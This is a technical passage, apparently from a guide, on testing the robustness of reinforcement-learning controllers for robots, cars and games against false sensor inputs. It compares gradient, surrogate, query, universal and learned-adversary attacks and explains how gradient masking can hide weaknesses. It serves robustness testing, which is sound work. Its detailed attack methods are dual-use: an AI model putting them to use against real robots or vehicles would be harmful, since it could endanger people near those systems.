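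The random start can also weaken the attack, because MaxDiff does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. With the linear cart controller, shifting the push by 0.16 to the left scores the same as shifting it by 0.16 to the right, so the starting point determines which shift the attack finds. If the tester draws a new starting point at every time step, the false pushes point left and right at random and largely cancel. Starting from the previous step's perturbation makes them more consistent.

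The best objective varies from task to task. Zhang and colleagues attacked standard PPO controllers for three simulated robots, using the V(õ) substitute for their critic attack. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average return fell from 3,168 to 1,799 under the critic attack and to 1,505 under MaxDiff. On Humanoid, the return was 5,271 without an attack, 5,495 under the critic attack and 1,140 under MaxDiff, so a tester who had run only the critic attack would have missed a severe weakness. On the two-legged walker described earlier, MaxDiff lowered the return only to 4,469, almost the same as random noise. Robust Sarsa, the attack with a newly trained critic, did far more damage there.

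*ARB4WM* compared five attack objectives on a larger scale, using four controllers from the Dreamer family. These controllers carry an internal state from one camera frame to the next and use a learned model to predict that state. The benchmark has ten robot-arm tasks and ten tasks such as walking and balancing, with 20 runs per test. For each of the 80 pairs of controller and task, *ARB4WM* reports which objective lowered performance most.

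| Objective | Pairs in which it did the most damage |
|---|---|
| Lower the estimated value | 32 of 80 |
| Make the action more random | 28 of 80 |
| Change the action distribution (MaxDiff) | 12 of 80 |
| Change the internal state | 4 of 80 |
| Make the internal state disagree with the model's prediction | 4 of 80 |

Running only MaxDiff would therefore have missed the most damaging objective in 68 of 80 cases. The value attack's success is surprising because it did poorly on Humanoid. It may have worked here because a Dreamer controller's critic and action network both take the same internal state as input. A perturbation that lowers the value estimate also changes the input to the action network, and part of the change can persist to the next frame.

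The count may understate the strength of two objectives, the one that measures a change in actions and the one that measures a change in internal state. *ARB4WM* starts every attack at the clean frame, where both objectives have zero gradient. They still had some effect, possibly because these controllers draw part of their internal state at random, so two passes over the same frame can differ. A random start might have made both attacks stronger.

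The benchmark also varied which frames the attacker could change. It reports each result as a fraction of the maximum score, averaged across budgets. On four tasks, the Dreamer controller scored 0.585 when the prediction attack altered every frame, 0.748 when it altered only the first half of the episode, and 0.802 when it altered only the second half. Altering every other frame gave 0.803, and altering every fourth frame gave 0.950. *ARB4WM* attributes the greater harm from early attacks to errors that persist in the controller's memory. However, a controller without memory could show the same pattern, because a robot that falls early loses the rewards for the rest of the episode.

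### FGSM and PGD on the same controllers

The driving study by Mohan and colleagues gives the clearest example of PGD finding more than FGSM. They trained three models on recordings from intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. Two of them, a simple network with two hidden layers and a transformer, use behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded human driving directly. The third uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a second network learns to distinguish human paths from the model's, while the model learns to produce paths that the second network mistakes for human ones. Each model receives 97 numbers that describe the car, its lane and up to ten nearby road users, and predicts the car's next 20 positions.

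The team ran the models in a test car at three crossings and changed the inputs by up to ε = 0.05. Without an attack, the predicted final position was less than 0.1 m off. The table gives the error of the final position under attack, in metres. (The study lists day and night conditions among its contributions but breaks down its results only by crossing.)

| Model | Attack | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 |
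|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, simple network | FGSM | 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.90 |
| | PGD | 5.30 | 7.99 | 5.88 |
| Behaviour cloning, transformer | FGSM | 1.89 | 1.93 | 1.91 |
| | PGD | 6.80 | 5.36 | 6.81 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | FGSM | 1.92 | 2.95 | 1.92 |
| | PGD | 5.85 | 7.97 | 5.27 |

PGD caused errors 2.7 to 4.2 times as large as FGSM did. It also showed differences between the models that FGSM did not. Eight of the nine FGSM errors were between 1.89 and 1.93 m, so the models looked almost equally robust under FGSM. Under PGD, the transformer had the largest error at the first and third crossings and the smallest at the second, where its error was 2.6 m smaller than those of the other two models.

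Part of the gap probably comes from the loss, which is the squared error of the predicted path. At the clean observation, the path is off by only a few centimetres and the loss is close to its minimum, so FGSM's single gradient depends mostly on the small error the model already makes. After PGD's first step the error is larger, and later gradients give more weight to the inputs that affect the path most. This resembles a milder form of MaxDiff's zero-gradient problem.

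These errors don't translate directly into crashes, because the predictions never steered the car. The budget is also uneven, because the same limit of 0.05 applies to every input regardless of its unit. It allows an error of 5 cm in another car's position, but if lane curvature is in inverse metres, it can turn a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 m. The attack also alters the entries that mark whether a road user exists. These are always 0 or 1 in real data, so a simple validity check would catch the changes.

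FGSM can do as well as PGD. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested both on a simulated four-legged robot on hilly ground, with ten episodes per attack and ε = 0.125. The average reward was 0.920 without an attack, 0.811 under FGSM and 0.827 under PGD, and the robot fell twice under each attack. The difference in reward between the two attacks is much smaller than its standard error of about 0.065. The hills made the robot unstable anyway, since it also fell once under random noise.

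PGD looked stronger on the other two terrains. The reward on flat ground was 0.831 under PGD and 0.932 under FGSM, and among obstacles it was 0.744 and 0.820. Even these differences come from few episodes. On flat ground, the robot fell three times in ten under PGD and never under FGSM, which could still be chance. The Nesterov variant did more damage than PGD on hills and among obstacles (0.784 and 0.691), but slightly less on flat ground (0.838).

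FGSM may also match or beat PGD for several other reasons. If the controller is nearly linear within the budget, the gradient signs barely change and both attacks end at the same point. If the controller is very fragile, both may reduce its score to the minimum. Fischer and colleagues brought undefended controllers to the minimum score in Pong and Freeway with one gradient step, and Zhang and colleagues obtained the same scores with ten-step PGD at almost the same ε.

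PGD's usual settings can also make it less damaging than FGSM. Ten steps of ε/10 from the clean observation leave some readings well inside their limits, while FGSM pushes every reading with a nonzero gradient to its limit. The larger perturbation can reduce the return more even if it gives a lower loss. This may be why FGSM did more damage than PGD to the deep Q-network controller in the RoAd-RL tests. *ARB4WM* reports that multi-step attacks were especially damaging, but its main scores average single-step and multi-step results. If a controller keeps 0.7 of its score under one and 0.3 under the other, the average of 0.5 overstates its robustness to the stronger attack.

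### Signs that a gradient attack has failed

If PGD does less damage than FGSM, the tester should first compare their losses on a fixed set of recorded observations. PGD can avoid ending with a lower loss than FGSM by starting from FGSM's result and keeping the highest-loss point it visits. If its loss is still lower, the likely causes are a poor step size, a programming error, or gradient masking, in which the gradients are too small or erratic to guide the search. If PGD reaches a higher loss but does less damage, the search works, but the loss it maximizes is a poor measure of damage.

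If extra steps do no more damage, that can also be a warning. This check needs a fixed step size, because if the tester keeps α = ε/K and raises K, the attack takes smaller steps but can't travel any further. When Zhang and colleagues attacked their most robust game controllers with 50 steps instead of 10, the scores didn't drop any lower.

How reassuring that result is depends on how many of the controller's actions provably can't change at this budget of 1/255. For controllers trained by the same method, Nie and colleagues report that share as 100% in Pong and Freeway, so no attack could have done more there. In RoadRunner it is only 60%, and an attack that stops improving after ten steps is much weaker evidence that the remaining actions can't be changed.

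Damage should also become severe once the budget is large enough. The method's Pong controller kept a perfect score of 21 at ε = 3/255 but fell to −19.75 at 5/255, so the attack could find harmful inputs. By contrast, the controller that Nie and colleagues built for Jumper, a platform game, scored 9.10 on its training levels both without an attack and under PGD at 40/255. The same attack reduced a competing controller's score from 6.59 to 1.44.

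Their controller may be that robust, since its design limits how fast the action scores can change. The attack may also have failed to find perturbations that would change the controller's action. Nie and colleagues note that operations inside this type of network make it hard to train with gradients, and PGD's gradients pass through the same operations. A proof that the gap between the top two action scores stays above 2ε would settle the question.

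If camera images have pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.5 can turn every frame a uniform grey, so the worst-case return can't be higher than the return on grey frames. If the controller does better under PGD than on grey frames, PGD is weaker than an attack that needs no gradient. If the controller does well even on grey frames, the task can be done without the camera, so a high return at a large budget isn't evidence that the attack failed.

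## Checks that do not rely on the controller's own gradients

A gradient attack may do little damage because the controller is robust, or because the gradients give the attack no useful direction even though harmful inputs exist. This second case is called gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree. To check whether masking explains a good result, a tester can repeat the test with attacks that don't use the controller's gradients. If one of them does more damage within the same budget, the gradient attack missed a more harmful input.

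### Sources of masking in a controller

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes of gradient masking in defended image classifiers: operations with no usable gradient, randomness, and long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. Controllers often contain such operations for ordinary engineering reasons, so masking can occur even without an added defence.

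A motor's limits can make FGSM miss an attack. Suppose a controller computes v = 3x₁ + 5x₂ from two readings and sends v to a motor that accepts commands from −1 to 1. If v = 1.5, the motor receives 1. Slightly changing either reading leaves the command at 1, so the command's gradient is zero and FGSM changes neither reading. Yet an attacker with ε = 0.1 can subtract 0.1 from both readings, which lowers v, and therefore the command, to 0.7.

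Many networks limit their output with the smooth function tanh instead. Its slope at 10 is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, which would still be enough for FGSM because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. But in 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, so software that computes the slope as 1 − tanh² gets zero. Attacking v, the value before the limit, avoids the problem in both cases.

Discretised actions cause the same problem. If a controller rounds its steering to a few allowed values, the output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few thresholds. Huang and colleagues avoided this with their DQN controllers by attacking the action scores. For quantised inputs, such as a distance rounded to the nearest 5 cm, the usual method is to round when running the controller but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient.

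A filter can mask gradients at one time step and let the attack through at the next. Suppose a controller uses the median of its last three readings, which are 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 from oldest to newest. A tiny change to the newest reading doesn't affect the median, so the gradient with respect to that reading is zero. Subtracting 0.1 from the newest reading lowers the median only from 0.51 to 0.50. But if the next true reading is 0.53 and the attacker subtracts 0.1 again, the median is 0.43 instead of 0.52.

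A stochastic policy draws its action at random from a distribution. If the random part has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a perturbation shifts the mean action by 0.01, an attacker who sees only sampled actions needs about 3,200 pairs of samples to measure that shift with a standard error of 0.005. A tester with access to the network can attack the mean directly.

### The lesson from image classification

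For years, researchers working on image classifiers mistook gradient masking for robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. They circumvented seven, using techniques tailored to how each one disrupted gradients.

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). According to a later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), the checklist says that testers should not use FGSM, should apply a diverse set of attacks, and should verify that attacks adapted to the defence do better than black-box attacks and brute-force search. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

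That warning proved justified when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the defences' developers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines three gradient-based attacks that need no manual tuning with Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. It is a sensible minimum, but it isn't tailored to how a particular controller clips its output or filters its readings, so the tester has to trace the path from sensor to motor and adapt the attack to each operation along it.

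*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break each new defence. It considers adversarial training robust in practice, but only against the threat model used in training.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

A training method can mask gradients on its own. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares image classifiers trained by supervised learning with classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, each image was a state and each label an action, with a reward of 1 for the correct label. The classifier guessed uniformly at random half the time during training. Reinforcement learning needed 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for supervised training.

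On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reinforcement learning raised a six-layer network's accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 91% to 88%. Accuracy under PGD rose less on two datasets with 100 classes each, from 3% to 13% on CIFAR-100 and from 6% to 18% on ImageNet-100.

The PGD attack took 250 steps with an l2 budget of 7.0. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, that budget allows each to change by about an eighth of its full range. An accuracy of 56% under such a large budget is itself a reason to suspect that the attack failed.

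Other attacks confirmed the suspicion. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. It includes versions of both classifiers that also received adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data.

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, adversarial training | Reinforcement learning, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0 | 55.8 | 5.0 | 48.6 |
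| APGD-CE (PGD with automatic step sizes) | 15.4 | 16.7 | 24.9 | 36.3 |
| Square Attack | 11.6 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 32.4 |
| Images attacked on the supervised classifier | 5.8 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 30.9 |

The budget may differ between rows, because the supervised classifier did better under APGD-CE than under plain PGD, which would be odd if both attacks had the same budget. Comparisons within each row are still fair, and the advantage of reinforcement learning without adversarial training almost disappears outside the PGD row.

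The transferred images are the clearest evidence of gradient masking. In Zou and colleagues' transfer test, the reinforcement-learning classifier was 49% accurate when they ran PGD on it directly, but only 8% accurate when they computed the perturbations on the supervised classifier. Images that fooled the classifier therefore existed, but PGD on its own gradients mostly failed to find them.

Measurements of the gradients suggest why. Between successive PGD steps, the cosine similarity of the gradients was about 0.8 for the supervised classifier and about −0.2 for the other, so each step tended to undo part of the last. The other's gradients were also about a sixth as large during the attack. Their unstable direction is a more likely cause than their size, perhaps made worse by steps that were too long. Small gradients alone wouldn't have stopped this attack from moving, because l2 PGD scales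 every step to the same length. A tester can log the cosine similarity and size of the gradients during any PGD run with almost no extra computation.

Zou and colleagues tested image classifiers, not controllers. Their classifiers made one decision per image, which did not affect the next, and were trained with a simpler algorithm than most controllers are. Single-step gradient attacks were enough to ruin the performance of the undefended game controllers that Huang and colleagues and Fischer and colleagues tested, so reinforcement learning does not reliably mask a controller's gradients. The study by Zou and colleagues still gives a reason to check for masking even in a controller with no deliberate defence, and it suggests doing so by computing the perturbations on a copy trained by supervised learning.

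### Attacks transferred from a surrogate

A tester can make that copy by imitation, recording the controller's observations and actions and training a new network, the surrogate, to predict the actions from the observations. The tester then runs PGD on the surrogate at every time step, feeds the perturbed observation to the real controller, and measures the return. Because the surrogate learns only from recorded observations and actions, it can be a smooth network even if the controller clips, rounds or filters.

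The recording can be as short as 5,000 time steps, which is what Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) used to train surrogates for attacking teams of cooperating agents in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They also built an attack that needs no record of the actions. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then perturbs the observations to make the predictions as wrong as possible, so that the agents have conflicting information about where things are. In most of their StarCraft combat tasks, this attack beat the imitation surrogate at many budgets, and in two of them it came close to an attack with full access to the weights.

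Transfer can also fail. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* gives two reasons: the surrogate may make decisions differently from the controller, and the perturbation may exploit quirks that only the surrogate has. Good agreement on clean observations doesn't rule out either, so the tester should also compare the two networks' actions on perturbed observations. Several surrogates from different random starts make a failure less likely to be an accident of one network. (Trained adversaries, which the next section covers, can transfer as well: Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that an opponent trained against one robot policy sometimes did more harm to another.)

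Fan and colleagues tried their surrogate attack on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The controller received 128 numbers from an image encoder plus the robot's speed and turning rate. The attack changed these numbers by up to 0.1 each, rather than altering the camera's view.

| Attack on the robot | Runs in which it left the track |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Uniform noise | 0 of 5 |
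| Controller's own safety critic | 3 of 10 |
| Surrogate, maximum change in action | 4 of 10 |
| Surrogate, learned safety objective | 17 of 19 |
| Controller's own gradients, either objective | 5 of 5 each |

The critic had been trained to predict safety violations, but attacking it did little because its output was almost flat within the budget. Following its gradient mostly reduced the throttle. The masking was in the critic, and the controller's own gradients worked well. A tester who had seen only the critic's result would therefore have been wrong to conclude that the controller's gradients were at fault or that the controller was robust. The choice of objective also mattered more when the attack went through a surrogate.

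### Query attacks

A query attack feeds trial observations to the controller and learns from its outputs. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes attackers who see a score for every option from those who see only the final choice, and considers attackers who see scores generally stronger. For a controller with discrete actions, the scores are the action probabilities or values. If the actions are continuous, the attacker can tell from the action itself how far each trial moved it.

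One approach estimates the gradient by finite differences. For each reading i, the attacker computes

gᵢ ≈ [L(o + h eᵢ) − L(o − h eᵢ)] / 2h

where L is the loss, h is a small distance and eᵢ changes only reading i. The attacker can then use this estimate in PGD. Each estimate takes two queries per reading, which means 34 for a walker with 17 readings but 56,448 for the 28,224 pixel values in the Atari tests by Huang and colleagues. The distance h must also be large enough to cross any rounding. With readings rounded to 5 cm, an h of 1 cm usually returns zero, just as the true gradient does.

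Random search does not estimate a gradient. The attacker proposes a random change, keeps it if the loss rises, and repeats until the query budget runs out. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes SimBA, an image attack in which each proposal picks one vector from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and adds it to the image or subtracts it. The simplest version changes one pixel at a time.

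This version would fail on the clipped controller described above. Subtracting 0.1 from x₁ lowers v from 1.5 to 1.2, and subtracting 0.1 from x₂ lowers v to 1.0, so neither change alone affects the command. Finite differences fail for the same reason, even with h = 0.1. The search succeeds if it also keeps changes that leave the loss the same, or if it starts by moving every reading by +ε or −ε at random. One in four such starts lowers both readings. With many readings, mixing changes to single readings with changes to whole groups of readings is safer than using either alone.

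Random search only compares loss values, so the loss needn't be differentiable. In a simulator that can save and restore its state, the tester can score each proposal by running the system forward a few steps and checking how close the robot comes to falling. This takes far more computation than querying the network, so *SEBA* (2025), a black-box attack on controllers that act from images, counts queries to the controller separately from interactions with the environment. A test report needs both counts, since a random search that stopped after 50 queries per observation is much weaker evidence of robustness than one that ran for 5,000.

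### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every observation. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built one from a single recorded episode. Their method, UAP-S, keeps the observations in which the controller clearly prefers some actions to others and goes through them in turn. If the current pattern doesn't change the controller's action, the method makes the smallest addition to the pattern that does, then trims the pattern to the allowed size. It stops once the pattern changes the action in 95% of the recorded observations. A simpler method averages the gradients over many observations and takes the sign of each entry.

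Both methods use gradients from a copy of the controller, so gradient masking can still weaken them. Pooling many observations helps because a flat gradient at some of them no longer stops the attack. A tester who distrusts the gradients can find the pattern by random search instead. The walker's pattern has only 17 numbers, so it is practical to score each candidate by the return over whole episodes.

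Tekgul and colleagues also attacked a defended DQN controller for Pong. The defence, Visual Foresight, predicts each frame from earlier ones and uses the prediction when the real frame looks manipulated. With ε = 0.01, the defended controller kept a perfect score of 21 under FGSM, so testing with FGSM alone would have made it look completely robust. But it scored 0.7 under UAP-S and the minimum of −21 under the averaged-gradient pattern.

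They attacked PPO controllers on two simulated robots, with perturbation budgets (ε) up to 0.2, and averaged the return over 50 episodes. On Humanoid, FGSM did the most damage at these budgets. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, UAP-S did more damage than FGSM from ε = 0.12 upward, even though UAP-S added the same perturbation at every step and FGSM computed a new one each time.

This doesn't show whether universal attacks are stronger than good per-step attacks, because all the attacks on the two robots tried to lower V(õ), the weak objective from the previous section. Tekgul and colleagues report that the attacks needed ε of at least 0.2 to be effective. A constant pattern is also useful in a safety test because it resembles a set of badly calibrated sensors, which is a more plausible fault than an error that changes direction at every step.

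### Random noise as a floor

Uniform noise, which draws each error at random between −ε and ε, requires the least computation of these checks. An attack that does less damage than noise has failed, regardless of its loss curve.

The type of noise matters. Andam and colleagues also tried random signs at full size, errors that all point the same way, and errors that drift slowly towards +ε, and at each budget they used whichever noise gave the lowest return. Random signs are an easy improvement on uniform noise because every reading gets a full-size error, which typically shifts a linear controller's action about 1.7 times as far.

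Random noise sometimes does more harm than a sophisticated attack. In a simulated drone task with ε = 0.10, Fan and colleagues measured an average safety cost of 129 per episode under uniform noise, out of a possible 300, but only 66 under their surrogate attack. An attack with the same objective that used the controller's own gradients reached 267, so the surrogate attack had missed harmful inputs.

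Withstanding noise is much weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding an attack. In a simulated driving task, Fan and colleagues tested three controllers trained with perturbed observations. The controllers' safety costs under noise were between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for the undefended controller, but rose to between 65 and 72 under the surrogate attack.

### A car with five steering values

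A small driving experiment shows how discretised actions can make a sensor attack look harmless. *Robustness of Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, a 2024 conference poster by He, Zhao and Mori, reports tests on a simulated racing car whose only steering values were −0.5, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.5. When the car was turning and already off-centre towards the inside of the turn, the attack shifted the angle and position readings by 0.1 or 0.3 in a direction meant to cause a collision, but it almost never succeeded.

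He and colleagues then attacked the steering instead of the sensors, changing the chosen value to a neighbouring one. This caused a collision in about 60% of 50 runs with a stricter trigger, and in 78% with a trigger that switched on more often. They attribute the failure of the sensor attack to the coarse steering, because small errors in the readings rarely changed the chosen value.

The experiment supports that explanation but is weak evidence of robustness to false readings. The sensor errors had a fixed size and direction, and He and colleagues say they didn't optimise them for this controller. Suppose the car steers at 0.1 until its measured offset passes 0.4, and at 0.5 beyond that. An error of 0.1 doesn't change the steering when the true offset is 0.25, but makes it five times as sharp when the true offset is 0.35. An attacker who queried the controller could find such thresholds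 and wait for the car to approach one.

The action attack changed the steering every time it was active, often by a large amount, while the sensor attack first had to push a reading across a threshold. The success rates therefore don't show that the action channel is inherently more vulnerable. A fairer test would search at each moment for the smallest false reading that changes the steering, then check whether those changes lead to a collision.

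## Attackers trained to plan over a whole episode

The attacks in the last two sections mostly choose each false observation for its effect at the current time step. A learned adversary trains against the controller over many episodes, usually by reinforcement learning, and can learn to make a change that does little harm now but sets up a failure later. The attacker that toppled the ANYmal walking robot was a learned adversary.

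### Why the worst action now may not give the worst episode

Suppose a controller starts in state A, where it has three actions. Action 1 ends the episode with a return of 10, action 2 leads to state B, and action 3 ends the episode with a return of 5. In B, a good action ends the episode with a return of 9 and a bad one with −10. Without an attack, the controller takes action 1. Assume the attacker has a large enough budget to trigger any of these actions.

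| Action in A | Return if the attack then stops | Return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | −10 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

MinQ steers the controller towards the action with the lowest estimated value, using the middle column. Its critic estimates values for the unattacked controller, which would take the good action in B, so it values action 2 at 9. MinQ therefore forces action 3, and the controller still gets 5. A planner uses the last column and forces action 2, then the bad action in B, which leaves the controller with −10.

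The last column comes from working backwards with the worst-case equation from the first section. The worst case in B is the lower of 9 and −10, which is −10. The worst case in A is then the lowest of 10, −10 and 5, which is also −10.

A more accurate critic would not help MinQ here, because 9 is the correct value for a controller that is not attacked again. The attacker assumes that the controller will do about as well under attack as without one, which *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) calls the pessimistic assumption.

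MinBest, which only makes the controller's preferred action less likely, might do better than MinQ by luck. If it happens to replace action 1 with action 2, it then pushes the controller towards the bad action in B, and the return is −10. If it replaces action 1 with action 3, the return is 5. This may be one reason no per-step objective was strongest on every task in the earlier comparisons.

Planning helps only if the attacker can carry out the later steps. If the budget is too small to trigger the bad action in B, action 2 really is worth 9, and forcing action 3 is the best attack.

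### Robust Sarsa: a new critic for a finished controller

MinQ can also fail because its critic is poor. Robust Sarsa, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, fixes this problem but not the lack of planning. The tester runs the finished controller without an attack and records each observation o, action a and reward r, together with the next observation o′ and action a′. (Sarsa is an older learning method named after this sequence of state, action, reward, state, action.) The tester then trains a new critic Q to minimise, over all the records,

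[r + γ Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]² + λ · max over â near a of [Q(o, â) − Q(o, a)]²

The first term pushes the critic's value for an action towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next action. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises the critic if its value changes sharply when the action changes slightly. In one setting, a slight change means at most 0.05 on actions scaled from 0 to 1.

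Without the second term, the critic might have a false dip. Suppose it assigns a value of 100 to a thrust of 0.30 but only 20 to a thrust of 0.31. The attack would then use its allowed perturbation to move the thrust to 0.31, even though both thrusts keep the drone in the air. But if λ is very large, the critic becomes nearly flat and gives the attack little direction. In their later tests, Zhang and colleagues trained critics with 30 different settings for each controller and reported the most damaging one.

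Once the critic is ready, the attack takes gradient steps on the false observation õ to lower Q(o, π(õ)), as MinQ does. It needs the controller's gradients and recorded runs with rewards, but not the critic from the controller's own training, so it can be used against controllers trained by PPO, which have no critic for individual actions.

The gain can be large. For example, the return of the two-legged walker in the first section fell to 914 under this attack. Combining Robust Sarsa with MaxDiff, which makes the action as different as possible from the clean one, sometimes does slightly more damage. In the Humanoid tests described earlier, Zhang and colleagues measured an average return of 1,036 under Robust Sarsa and 884 under the combination.

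Robust Sarsa still makes the pessimistic assumption, because its critic learns from runs without an attack. In the example above, even a perfect critic would assign action 2 a value of 9, so the attack would force action 3.

### SA-RL: a policy whose action is the perturbation

SA-RL, short for state-adversarial reinforcement learning, treats the attack itself as a control task. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2021. From the attacker's point of view, a fixed controller is simply part of the environment. The attacker receives the true state s, and its "action" is the false state ŝ that it sends to the controller. The next state then follows with probability

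p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard reinforcement learning method can train the attacker. Each training step works as follows:

1. The adversary, a neural network, receives the true state and outputs a perturbation with one number per reading.
2. The software clips the perturbation to the budget and adds it to the state.
3. The controller acts on the result, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state.
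4. The adversary receives −r as its own reward.

After each batch of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the adversary to increase its total reward, which lowers the controller's return.

In the example, the adversary gets a reward of 10 whenever it triggers action 2 and then the bad action. With enough training, it learns that a false observation that triggers action 2 is valuable, even though it brings no immediate reward.

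If the controller is fixed and has no memory, the optimal policy in this new decision process is provably the optimal attack on it. A neural network trained by trial and error may not reach that optimum, which is why Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they name their attack. For controllers with memory, they gave the adversary a memory too.

SA-RL doesn't use the controller's weights or gradients, so gradient masking can't weaken it. It does need the true state and the reward, which a tester can get from a simulator but an outsider who could only watch a robot at work can't. It also takes a lot of computation, because the controller has to run in its environment for a very long time. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries against each controller, with different learning rates and other settings, and reported the strongest. Their controller for Ant, a simulated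 four-legged robot, had trained for 10 million steps. If each adversary trained for as long, 100 of them would need a billion steps, or about 230 days of non-stop running at 50 steps per second.

The other difficulty is the size of the search. The adversary must learn to choose a number for each of Ant's 111 readings at every step. For the Atari controllers in the first section, it would have to choose 28,224 numbers.

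### PA-AD: a director and an actor

Many different false observations make the controller take the same action, so the attacker can use any of them. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, use this to shrink the search. Their method, policy adversarial actor director (PA-AD), has two parts. The director is a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose which action the controller should take. The actor is an optimisation routine that needs no training and searches within the budget for a false observation that produces this action.

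At each step, the director receives the true state and proposes a target action â. If the controller always takes its highest-scoring action, the actor looks for the false observation õ that maximises

π(â | õ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a | õ)

This is the target action's score minus the highest score among the other actions. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, the actor instead minimises the distance ‖π(õ) − â‖. The controller then acts on õ, and the director receives the negative of the controller's reward.

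The attack works slightly differently on a controller that draws its action at random. The director outputs a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, for example away from "left" and towards "right", and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack always goes as far as it can in its chosen direction, so the director has to learn only the direction.

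In the example, the director has three options in state A and two in state B, regardless of how many readings the controller receives. For Ant, it chooses eight numbers, one for each motor, instead of 111, one for each reading. On Atari, it picks one of at most 18 actions instead of designing an image.

The director also learns which target actions are achievable. If no false observation within the budget triggers the target action, the controller takes a different action, and the director receives the reward that results from it. The director can then learn to choose another target in that state.

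PA-AD also has a proof that, for any finite decision process, fixed controller and budget, the best possible director gives the strongest attack. The proof assumes that the actor always finds the best false observation. In practice, the actor uses gradients and may fail, especially if the controller's gradients are masked, and training the director more cannot fully make up for this. This reliance on gradients is a weakness that PA-AD shares with PGD and that SA-RL avoids.

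| | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the controller's gradients | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Practice against the controller | No, only recorded runs with rewards | Long | Long, but usually shorter than for SA-RL |
| What the trained network outputs | The value of an action | A full perturbation (111 numbers for Ant) | A target action (8 numbers for Ant) |
| Work for each observation during the test | Several gradient steps | One pass through a network | One pass, then several gradient steps |
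| Optimal in theory | No | Yes, if training finds the optimum | Yes, if training finds the optimum and the actor never fails |

### Results on undefended controllers

In 2021, Sun and colleagues compared these attacks on PPO controllers for four simulated robots. The controllers had no defence, so the figures show how much the attacks differ on easy targets. Each figure is an average return over 50 episodes.

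| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The Ant controller kept 93% of its return under random noise and 5% under Robust Sarsa, and its return was negative under both learned adversaries. Zhang and colleagues observed that Robust Sarsa made Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving, while SA-RL made them run in the opposite direction, which produces a negative return. For a robot near a cliff or a person, running the wrong way could be far worse than standing still.

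PA-AD did the most damage on three of the four robots, but SA-RL did more on HalfCheetah. The gap is nearly six times its standard error over the test episodes, so chance variation between episodes doesn't explain it. A different training run of either adversary might still have changed the order. The SA-RL results match those that Zhang and colleagues had published as the best of 100 to 200 adversaries, so SA-RL had plenty of attempts. The number of readings doesn't explain the difference either, because the walker, where PA-AD did more damage, has 17, the same as HalfCheetah.

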